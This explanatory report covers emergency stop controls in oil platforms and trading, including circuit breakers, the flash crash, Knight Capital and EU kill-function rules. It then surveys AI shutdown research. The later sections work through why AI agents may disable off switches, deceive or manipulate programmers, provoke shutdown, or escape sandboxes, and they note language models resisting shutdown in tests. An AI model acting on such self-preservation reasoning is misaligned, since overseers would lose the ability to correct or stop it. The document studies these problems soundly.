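The regulation also requires valves that divide the platform into sections. Some sit below the seabed in the wells, others on the wellheads, in the processing plant, at the pipelines and between fire areas. When they close, a leak can feed a fire only with the oil and gas left in its section. In its guidance, Havtil advises designers to place enough valves that a fire in one section cannot spread out of control, and to base the calculation on cautious assumptions about the fire's size and duration.

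Automatic detectors can start most of these levels, but a person normally starts the abandonment level. That level cuts power that the people on board may still need, and no sensor can detect whether they have reached the lifeboats.

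## Trading algorithms: market halts and kill functions, 1987 to today

### Market-wide halts

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The financial industry responded the next year with a system for halting the whole stock market, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*. Its stated purpose was to give traders more information and a better chance to assess it when prices moved sharply.

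Traders call such a halt a circuit breaker. It gives people time to find out why prices are falling and gives possible buyers time to come forward. It can also do harm, because it prevents anyone who urgently needs cash from selling.

The first thresholds were numbers of points on the Dow, so they became tighter in percentage terms as the index rose. A fall of 350 points, for example, would have been about a sixth of the index in 1988 but was less than 5% by 1997. The halts took effect on only one day before 2020. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. After trading resumed, the fall reached 550 points by 3:30, which closed the market for the day.

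The exchanges then switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. A 10% fall before 2 p.m. stopped trading for an hour, and a 20% fall before 1 p.m. stopped it for two. After a crash in 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked a panel of former officials, economists and industry figures to review the rules. In *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), the panel, known as the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, called the halts unnecessarily long for electronic markets and warned that they might add to uncertainty. They were that long partly because the New York Stock Exchange had once needed the time to reopen.

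US stock trading now halts when the S&P 500, a broad index, falls by 7%, 13% or 20%. JD Supra traces these thresholds to an SEC release of 31 May 2012. The first two halts last 15 minutes each. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 7% falls halted trading on four days, and the index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were judging their own rule.

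### The flash crash and the five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. This did not trigger a market-wide halt because the Dow fell by just under 10%. Under the rules of the time, even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m.

A much shorter pause did take effect in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. One institution was using an algorithm to sell a large number of E-minis, and the price was dropping fast. A falling price can trigger stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price reaches a given level. Those sales can push the price down far enough to trigger more.

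The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had a function called stop logic to interrupt such cascades. At 2:45:28 p.m., stop logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* explains that during a pause traders could still submit orders, which the exchange could match against the waiting stop-loss orders.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee judged that the pause "worked effectively", because it gave buyers' computers a chance to enter orders and the price rebounded immediately. Nobody can know whether the price would have rebounded without the pause, but the timing supports the committee's view. According to FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices soon narrowed, but the number of orders waiting near the current price remained much lower than before.

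The pause covered only futures. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several shares, including Procter & Gamble and Accenture, under its own rule, but other exchanges did not necessarily follow that rule. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, reported that orders went to those other exchanges and the shares kept falling. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, when the futures had been recovering for more than two minutes. The exchanges later cancelled trades at such prices.

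The committee also doubted that five seconds would always be enough. That afternoon, many high-frequency trading systems had shut down until senior staff could review events and restart them by hand. If most of the likely buyers' systems are off, repeated five-second pauses give only the remaining computers time to respond. The committee therefore recommended that regulators and futures exchanges consider a second, longer pause if the first does not attract buyers.

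### Price bands on single shares

In June 2010 the SEC and the exchanges introduced a pause for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every exchange stopped trading it for at least five minutes. The committee supported the rule but found faults in it. Trading stayed paused even if buyers had already returned. A single mistaken trade could also go through and set off the pause, much as a faulty sensor can needlessly shut down a refinery.

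The committee proposed a milder first step. Exchanges would refuse trades outside a price band, and would pause trading in a share only if its price stayed at the edge of the band. A mistaken order far from the current price then can't produce a trade, and trading can return to normal as soon as somebody offers a better price.

US exchanges now work this way. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the US government's investor education site, the band extends a set percentage above and below the share's average price over the preceding five minutes. For a share that has averaged $50, a 5% band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. Less traded and cheaper shares have wider bands, and many bands double during the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

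Together with the market-wide halts, the bands form a graduated control:

| Trigger | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A share's price reaches the edge of its band | Trades in that share can take place only inside the band | When the price moves back, or after 15 seconds |
| The price does not move back within 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses | After five minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, before 3:25 p.m. | All US share trading halts | After 15 minutes |
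| The S&P 500 falls 13%, before 3:25 p.m. | All US share trading halts | After 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20%, at any time | All US share trading halts | The next trading day |

### China's halts of January 2016

China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016 and abandoned them within the week. HowStuffWorks' *What Causes Stock Market Trading to Halt?* lists the thresholds as moves of 5% and 7% in the CSI 300, an index of large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The first stopped trading for 15 minutes and the second for the rest of the day.

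On the first day, a Monday, the index fell 5% soon after 1 p.m. and trading paused. Within ten minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On Thursday the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. The fall reached 7% about two minutes after the pause ended, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened.

That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule. It denied that the halts were the main cause of the slump, but acknowledged that some investors had sold early as the index approached a threshold, which made it fall faster.

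China's weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders were also reasons for the market to fall, and prices kept falling later in January without any halts. But the thresholds were poorly spaced. The index had fallen more than 5% on several days in 2015, so the first halt was likely to occur often, and a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. India's three thresholds, by comparison, are 10%, 15% and 20%.

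### The magnet effect

Economists call the rush towards a threshold the magnet effect. Suppose an investor wants to sell today, sees a 30% chance that the market will close early, and expects a delay until tomorrow to cost 4% of the shares' value. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 4%, or 1.2%, so the investor gains by selling now at any discount smaller than that. The sale pushes the index down, which makes a closure more likely and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. With the same 30% chance of a 15-minute pause that would cost 0.5%, the investor would gain only by selling at a discount smaller than 0.15%.

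In a 1994 model by the finance economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders bring their trades forward when a halt seems near, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

Evidence of a magnet effect in real markets is mixed. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz studied the New York halt of October 1997 and found that traders hurried to trade before it. In Taiwan, where a daily limit could restrict trading in a share until the next day, David Cho and colleagues found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to an auction lasting a few minutes.

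These results fit the arithmetic above, in which a long halt gives people more reason to sell early than a short one. But the markets also differed in other ways, and a price that is already falling fast is likely to reach a threshold whether or not the threshold prompts anyone to sell. The research therefore supports short first halts and widely spaced thresholds, but it doesn't establish that thresholds generally make crashes worse.

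### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A market halt protects everyone from a general collapse, but it may do little about a single firm whose software malfunctions while the rest of the market works. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million to such a malfunction in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

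Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues to fill each parent order. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

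In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The failure then unfolded as follows:

- **From 27 July.** Technicians installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers. One of them missed the eighth server, which kept Power Peg. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed.
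- **8:01 a.m., 1 August.** An internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades, but they could not quickly tell where it was coming from.
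- **Over the next 45 minutes.** Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers as well.
- **About 10:15 a.m.** Knight stopped sending the orders.

SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

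### What a stop control would have needed

The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Disconnecting SMARS at 9:35 might have saved Knight most of the money. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A kill switch would not have provided that guidance. Disconnecting a major broker at the start of the trading day is costly, and staff who don't yet understand a fault will tend to look for its cause first.

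An automatic stop would have avoided the delay, but only if it compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. The SEC named this comparison as one of the missing controls. Knight's earlier checks examined orders before they reached SMARS. The 212 orders they examined were genuine, and the fault arose afterwards.

A limit on Knight's holdings could also have worked. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, and the positions exceeded 3,000 times that amount. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its main monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies that exceeded their profit and loss limits.

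Removing the new code was a rollback, a return to an earlier version, which is normally one of the safer responses to a bad update. It failed here because the earlier version was also faulty and the incoming orders had changed. Before a rollback, staff need to know that the earlier version is safe under present conditions. Knight's staff could have checked this more safely after disconnecting SMARS.

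Even if Knight had stopped trading promptly, it would have been left with the shares it had already traded. A firm in that position needs people who can sell or buy back the shares without moving prices further.

### The legal duties

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such a failure, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block mistaken orders, including duplicates, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for the firm or a customer. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

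The American rule concentrates on stopping bad orders before they leave the firm. The European Union added an explicit kill switch. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since 3 January 2018, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" on every exchange it is connected to. The duty covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also know which algorithm and which person or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders and leave the rest. This power does not extend to completed trades.

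*Kill functionality* (2017), published by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains that the regulation lets a firm with several systems use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one physical button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders, or any subset, at once. ESMA also suggested gradual procedures to limit disorder in the market.

Other articles deal with weaknesses like those at Knight:

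- Compliance staff must have access to the kill function, or be able to contact somebody who does at all times.
- The firm must have a policy for using the function, and must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated person turns it back on.
- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.
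- Every year the firm must test that its controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest volume of the past six months.

Exchanges and other trading venues have their own kill function, so cancelling orders does not depend entirely on the firm whose system has failed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires a venue to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it cannot cancel them itself for technical reasons, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the venue or a regulator has suspended the member from trading.

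These duties did not prevent a flash crash in Nordic shares on 2 May 2022. British regulators later found that a trader at Citigroup in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader overrode a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day. About $1.4 billion had been sold when the trader cancelled the order. The automatic block and the slow pace of selling had limited the damage before anyone used a stop, but the warnings had no effect.

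ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European regulator, reported that most firms had controls on outgoing orders but that these were "not always robust". It advised firms to consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change the logic of its kill switch. It also said that firms renting algorithms from outside suppliers should be able to suspend or end the trading themselves, without the supplier's consent or help.

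## Would an intelligent machine allow itself to be switched off? Theory from 1951 to 2026

### Turing and Wiener

The brakes, valves and trading programs described so far do nothing to prevent people from stopping them. In a radio talk that the BBC first broadcast on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, considered machines that might be harder to control. If a machine could think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" (quoted in the Turing Archive's *Turing Quotes*). He added that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humans would feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought the danger remote, but expected it within the next thousand years if it came at all.

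Turing mentioned the power supply only in passing. Nine years later, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) explained why even a working switch might not help. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. If a machine handles information faster than its operators can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". By 1960, checkers programs that learned from experience could beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

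Wiener compared the operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because their bodies send no information about the position of their limbs. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Knight Capital's staff faced a similar problem in 2012. They could have disconnected their order router at any time but spent 45 minutes trying to understand it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

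### Why most goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

Wiener also thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, but he did not explain how a machine's design might lead it to resist. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, offered an explanation in a March 2008 lecture (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009). He asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more chess, so almost any action that leads to shutdown scores badly against its goal. A sufficiently capable robot would therefore act to prevent shutdown.

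The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point in his book *Human Compatible* with a machine that fetches coffee. Suppose it has a 95% chance of success if nobody interferes, and a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If it disables the switch first, and the detour lowers the 95% to 93%, it succeeds 93% of the time because nobody can switch it off. A machine that ranks its actions only by the chance of delivering coffee will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death and no instruction to survive.

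Omohundro argued that such a system would also protect its goal from alteration, because a chess robot reprogrammed to play checkers would play less chess. That gives it a reason to resist shutdown, since operators often stop a machine to change it. He expected barriers to have limited use because a capable system would treat them as more problems to solve.

The argument has limits. Russell wrote that it holds for "more or less" any definite objective, and Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, highlights those words because somebody could choose an objective that shutdown satisfies. The machine must also be able to predict what its off switch does and find a way to interfere with it, and an ordinary chess program can do neither. The incentive to interfere may also be weak if interference is difficult or the task is nearly finished.

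Evidence from working systems is still limited, but some of it fits the theory. Conitzer cites an experiment in which programs trained to seek novelty learned to avoid dying in video games. The only effect of dying was a return to the start, which had become too familiar. In tests in 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some language models interfered with their own shutdown.

### The shutdown button problem

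An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist when people correct it, alter it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adds that the system must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve the programmers' control when it builds other systems or rewrites itself.

To make the subject manageable, they studied a single shutdown button. Their agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, assigns a number called a utility to each possible outcome. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. The agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

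1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious method is to reward the agent for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the size of the shutdown reward. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can leave them alone, or it can deceive them to lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Deceiving them reduces its normal work by 1 unit.

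| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent does best by preventing the button press if the reward for shutdown is low, and by provoking it if the reward is high. In the second case, Soares and colleagues warn, the agent might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. Honest behavior is its best option only when the rewards for shutdown and normal work are nearly equal. The programmers cannot just set them equal at the start, because the value of normal work changes. For example, an agent that unexpectedly wins a lottery can do more with its future, so it again has a reason to avoid shutdown.

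Another approach is to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent would still gain by influencing its programmers, and would look for methods that the definition of "deception" failed to cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. They also argue that nobody should build a machine that searches for such loopholes, even if the search fails.

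### Utility indifference

Their main candidate solution came from one of their co-authors, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent system would include the detonator, the explosives or the person in its plans. But if it valued the explosion exactly as much as continued operation, it would gain nothing by devoting effort to them.

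Armstrong achieved this balance by adding a correction to the utility of one outcome. In the version that Soares and colleagues tested, the agent's utility is U_N, the normal utility, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it is U_S + f, where U_S rewards a proper shutdown and f is the correction:

f = E[U_N, given no press] − E[U_S, given a press]

E stands for the expected value, which the agent calculates for each possible first action. The first term compensates the agent for everything it loses by shutting down, and the second takes away whatever it would gain. So after any given first action, the agent expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. If its prospects improve, as with the lottery win, the compensation rises too.

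The method meets the first requirement. The agent's first action fixes f before the agent sees the button, so f cannot affect its last choice, and shutting down gives it the most utility. The agent also pursues its normal goal until then, as the fifth requirement specifies. It will not give up any normal utility just to change the probability of a press.

It fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would reduce its normal utility by 0.01 units. Without this feature, a shutdown would go badly and reduce U_S by 1,000 units. But f subtracts the expected value of U_S, so f rises by 1,000 and cancels the loss. The agent is left with a gain of 0.01 and omits the feature. By the same reasoning, it would not make even the smallest sacrifice to keep its own shutdown mechanism working.

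A coin toss shows why it also fails the second and third requirements. The agent's normal goal gives it 10 units of utility for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a device that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility given no press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore calculates that building the device doubles its expected utility, although the coin is as likely to land tails as before.

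An agent of this kind has an incentive to arrange its own shutdown after any bad news. If it cannot reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button for it. It also has an incentive to remove anything that would cause the button to be pressed after good news. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about conditional events might remove these incentives. They considered the agent's failure to preserve the shutdown mechanism harder to fix, because it follows from the balancing itself.

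They left the problem open and added that U_S, the description of a good shutdown, is also hard to write. An agent constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of its machinery at once. Parts of the agent might need to stay active for days to take down what it had built. As with a reactor, the programmers would first have to work out what the safe state is.

### Safely interruptible agents

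In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied a narrower problem, which is that a program may learn to avoid interruptions if operators often interrupt it during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favors the actions that lead to more reward.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot then earns nothing, so a trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although nobody intended this and the reward for each job was correct.

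They proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behavior instead of as part of its surroundings. A signal makes the robot follow a different policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

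Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Both of the standard methods they examined keep a table of values, Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s. After each step, the program moves the value towards a target that combines the reward r with the value of what comes next. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

- **Q-learning** uses r + γ × the value of the *best* action in the next situation.
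- **Sarsa** uses r + γ × the value of the action that the agent *actually takes* next.

If an operator forces the robot to stop, Q-learning still updates its estimate using the value of the best available action. The interruption does not lower that estimate, so Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa uses the value of stopping instead, which lowers its estimates for the actions that led to the interruption.

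Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses an agent that can stay in one place and earn 0.9 at each step, or follow a route that earns 1 at each step but passes through a place where operators may interrupt it. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and the route is worth 2, but the route is worth at most 1.75 if operators interrupt at least half the time. Sarsa learns the lower value and stays where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning learns the value of 2 and takes the route. Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. When updating its table, it must use an action drawn from its own uninterrupted policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

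If operators always interrupted the agent in a certain place, it would never learn what lay beyond, so Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee depends on letting it ignore some interruptions early in training. Under one schedule they proved sufficient, the agent obeys the signal at step t with probability 1 − 1/log t. After a million steps, using natural logarithms, it would still ignore the signal about 7% of the time. That is too unreliable for an emergency stop, so a real robot would need a separate one.

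They also proved that an ideal agent, far beyond what any computer could run, can be safely interruptible in a very broad class of environments. They offered this as a counterexample to the idea that every superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. But the result holds only if designers build the agent in a particular way, and an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to keep the button working.

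Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all learning methods could be made safely interruptible. They were unsure about policy search, for example, which adjusts the agent's behavior directly instead of through a table of values. The question matters today because developers commonly train language models with methods of this kind. Scheduled interruptions were another open problem. An agent that knows it will be stopped at 2 a.m. should bring its work to a convenient point beforehand, but it cannot do this if it ignores interruptions when it plans.

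Safe interruptibility can also fail when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, described two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which delays both cars. He does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he can no longer use it safely, even when there is snow on the road. The paper showed that agents that learn only about their own actions can avoid this problem if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

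### How the press reported a "kill switch"

Orseau and Armstrong wrote in their summary that an operator might need "to press the big red button". The Oxford Martin School's announcement, *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (8 June 2016), accurately described the work as a way for people or automatic overseers to interrupt learning agents repeatedly and safely.

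News coverage presented this as an invention for stopping dangerous machines. TechRadar's *Don't panic* reported that Google was building a "kill switch" that would let operators turn off superintelligent systems, and joked that it would wind down a robot army. Further down, the article explained that AI systems should not want to disable the button. The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* had a similar headline but explained that a learning system might come to avoid interruptions.

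Orseau and Armstrong had assumed that the button already worked and asked how it would affect the agent's learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues called the press description misleading, because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". That is true of a warehouse robot but less certain for software that could copy itself to other computers, as Omohundro had said his chess robot would try to do.

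### The off-switch game

Utility indifference and safe interruptibility both try to remove the effect of a shutdown from the agent's calculations. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, all at the University of California, Berkeley, tried instead to give the machine a reason to leave its switch alone. They reasoned that a machine unsure of what people want can learn something when someone reaches for the switch.

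In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that has value U for a human. U may be positive or negative, and the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot tries to do what is best for the human, and it has three options:

- It can act at once. The expected value is E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and leave the decision to the human. A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative. The result is U in the first case and 0 in the second, so the expected value is E[max(U, 0)].

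max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The advantage of deferring over acting at once equals the harm that the human is expected to prevent.

But people make mistakes. The table compares two robots, each deferring to a human who never errs and to one who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. The first robot estimates a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. The second estimates a 95% chance of 10 and a 5% chance of −5.

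| Option | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | **9.25** |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | **3.2** | 7.55 |

The bold figures mark each robot's best choice when the human errs 20% of the time. For the first robot, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 from good actions that the human allows, minus 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 from bad ones that the human allows by mistake. That gives 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2. For the second, the same calculation gives 7.6 − 0.05 = 7.55. The human would wrongly stop so many good actions that the second robot does better to ignore the switch.

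Let G be the expected gain from the good outcomes and L the expected loss from the bad ones, each already multiplied by its probability. Deferring beats acting at once only if the human's error rate is below L/(G + L), and it beats switching off only if the rate is below G/(G + L). For the first robot, G is 6 and L is 8, so deferring is best if the human errs less than 43% of the time. For the second, G is 9.5 and L is 0.25, so the limit is 2.6%. As a robot becomes more confident that its action is good, it tolerates fewer human errors, and if it is certain, it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs.

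If the second robot's probabilities are accurate, people gain when it ignores them. But its confidence may be the fault that the human is trying to correct. If the first robot's figures are the true ones, the second robot produces −2 by acting instead of 3.2 by deferring, a loss of 5.2. If its own figures are right, deferring loses only 1.7. A designer who thinks the chance of such an error is more than about 25% should therefore make the robot defer regardless of its own estimate. The off-switch game provides no mechanism for that, because its robot always follows its estimate.

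Soares and colleagues had raised this objection two years before the game appeared. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it will learn from their reactions. But it will still resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop the drugging, because its uncertainty about what satisfies people doesn't extend to whether the goal itself is a mistake. In 2018 Ryan Carey constructed examples in which a programming error in the robot's model of human preferences removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

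Another objection, from the philosopher Sven Neth in 2025, is that an AI system might not value new information in the way the game assumes, or might not be sure that deferring would reveal what people actually prefer. The game also leaves out time. When events move as fast as they did at Knight, asking a person can take too long to be worthwhile, which is Wiener's problem again. Conitzer adds that people must be willing to use the switch as well as able to judge when to use it, and they may be reluctant to give up a system that benefits them.

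### Thornley's theorems

Particular utility functions had failed, but somebody might still find a better one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems that explain why finding one is difficult. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The theorems show that agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions of rational choice will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

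One of those conditions is completeness. Given any two outcomes, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or values them exactly equally. For example, an agent that makes paperclips might be designed to value shutting down today with 5 paperclips exactly as much as running for a month and making 100. If the month's output would be 101, the agent prefers to keep running, and if it would be 99, the agent prefers to shut down. The agent therefore has a reason to interfere with the button unless the month's output would be exactly 100.

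Thornley also found that a more patient agent will give up more to control its shutdown button. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit a day for as long as it runs. If each day counts half as much as the day before, all its future days together are worth 1 unit today. If each counts 99% as much, they are worth 99 units, and the agent would give up as much as that to prevent a permanent shutdown. This is a problem for designers, who want patient agents because useful projects take a long time.

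His proposed solution is to give up completeness. An agent could lack any preference between a short run and a long one, so that adding one paperclip, or ten, to the long run would still not make it preferable. The agent would still prefer more paperclips to fewer among runs of the same length, so it could do useful work. One objection comes from Omohundro, who argued that other agents can exploit someone with inconsistent preferences, and that self-improving systems would therefore remove such weaknesses. His example was a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles for nothing. An agent with gaps in its preferences need not make that mistake, because its preferences need not form a circle. But designers would still have to make sure that the gaps survived further training and applied to uncertain prospects as well as certain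 ones.

### Making shutdown the goal

If most goals give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, designers could instead make shutdown its goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argued in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that such a system would press its own off button if it could reach it. The shutdown would work as a tripwire, warning people that the system had become able to escape their control.

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the idea into what he calls a shutdown safety valve. The system's primary goal is to shut itself down quickly and without disturbing the world, and its secondary goal is to do the work that people want from it. It runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments), with the off button between them. A system strong enough to leave the inner sandbox presses the button and stops. A weaker one can't reach the button, so its best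 remaining option is to do the work. Like a dead man's control, the valve does not depend on anyone noticing the danger in time.

The designers must make the inner sandbox weak in the right places, so that every dangerous ability provides a quick way out. If unrestricted internet access would be dangerous, they can set up a public web page that shuts the system down the first time the system visits it. If they fear manipulation, they can provide puzzles about people's beliefs and intentions that are easier than manipulating a person. The outer sandbox should be as strong as possible.

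Conitzer sketches a proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous system. It rests on four conditions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test a system at that intermediate level before they try a more powerful one.
- The system they test will leave the inner sandbox and press the button immediately.
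- The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

The proof is that before building any dangerous system, developers would have tested a weaker one that pressed the button, and they would have stopped there. Conitzer calls the conditions strong and says he states them to show how hard a foolproof design would be. Designers would have to foresee every dangerous ability, and abilities would have to grow without large jumps.

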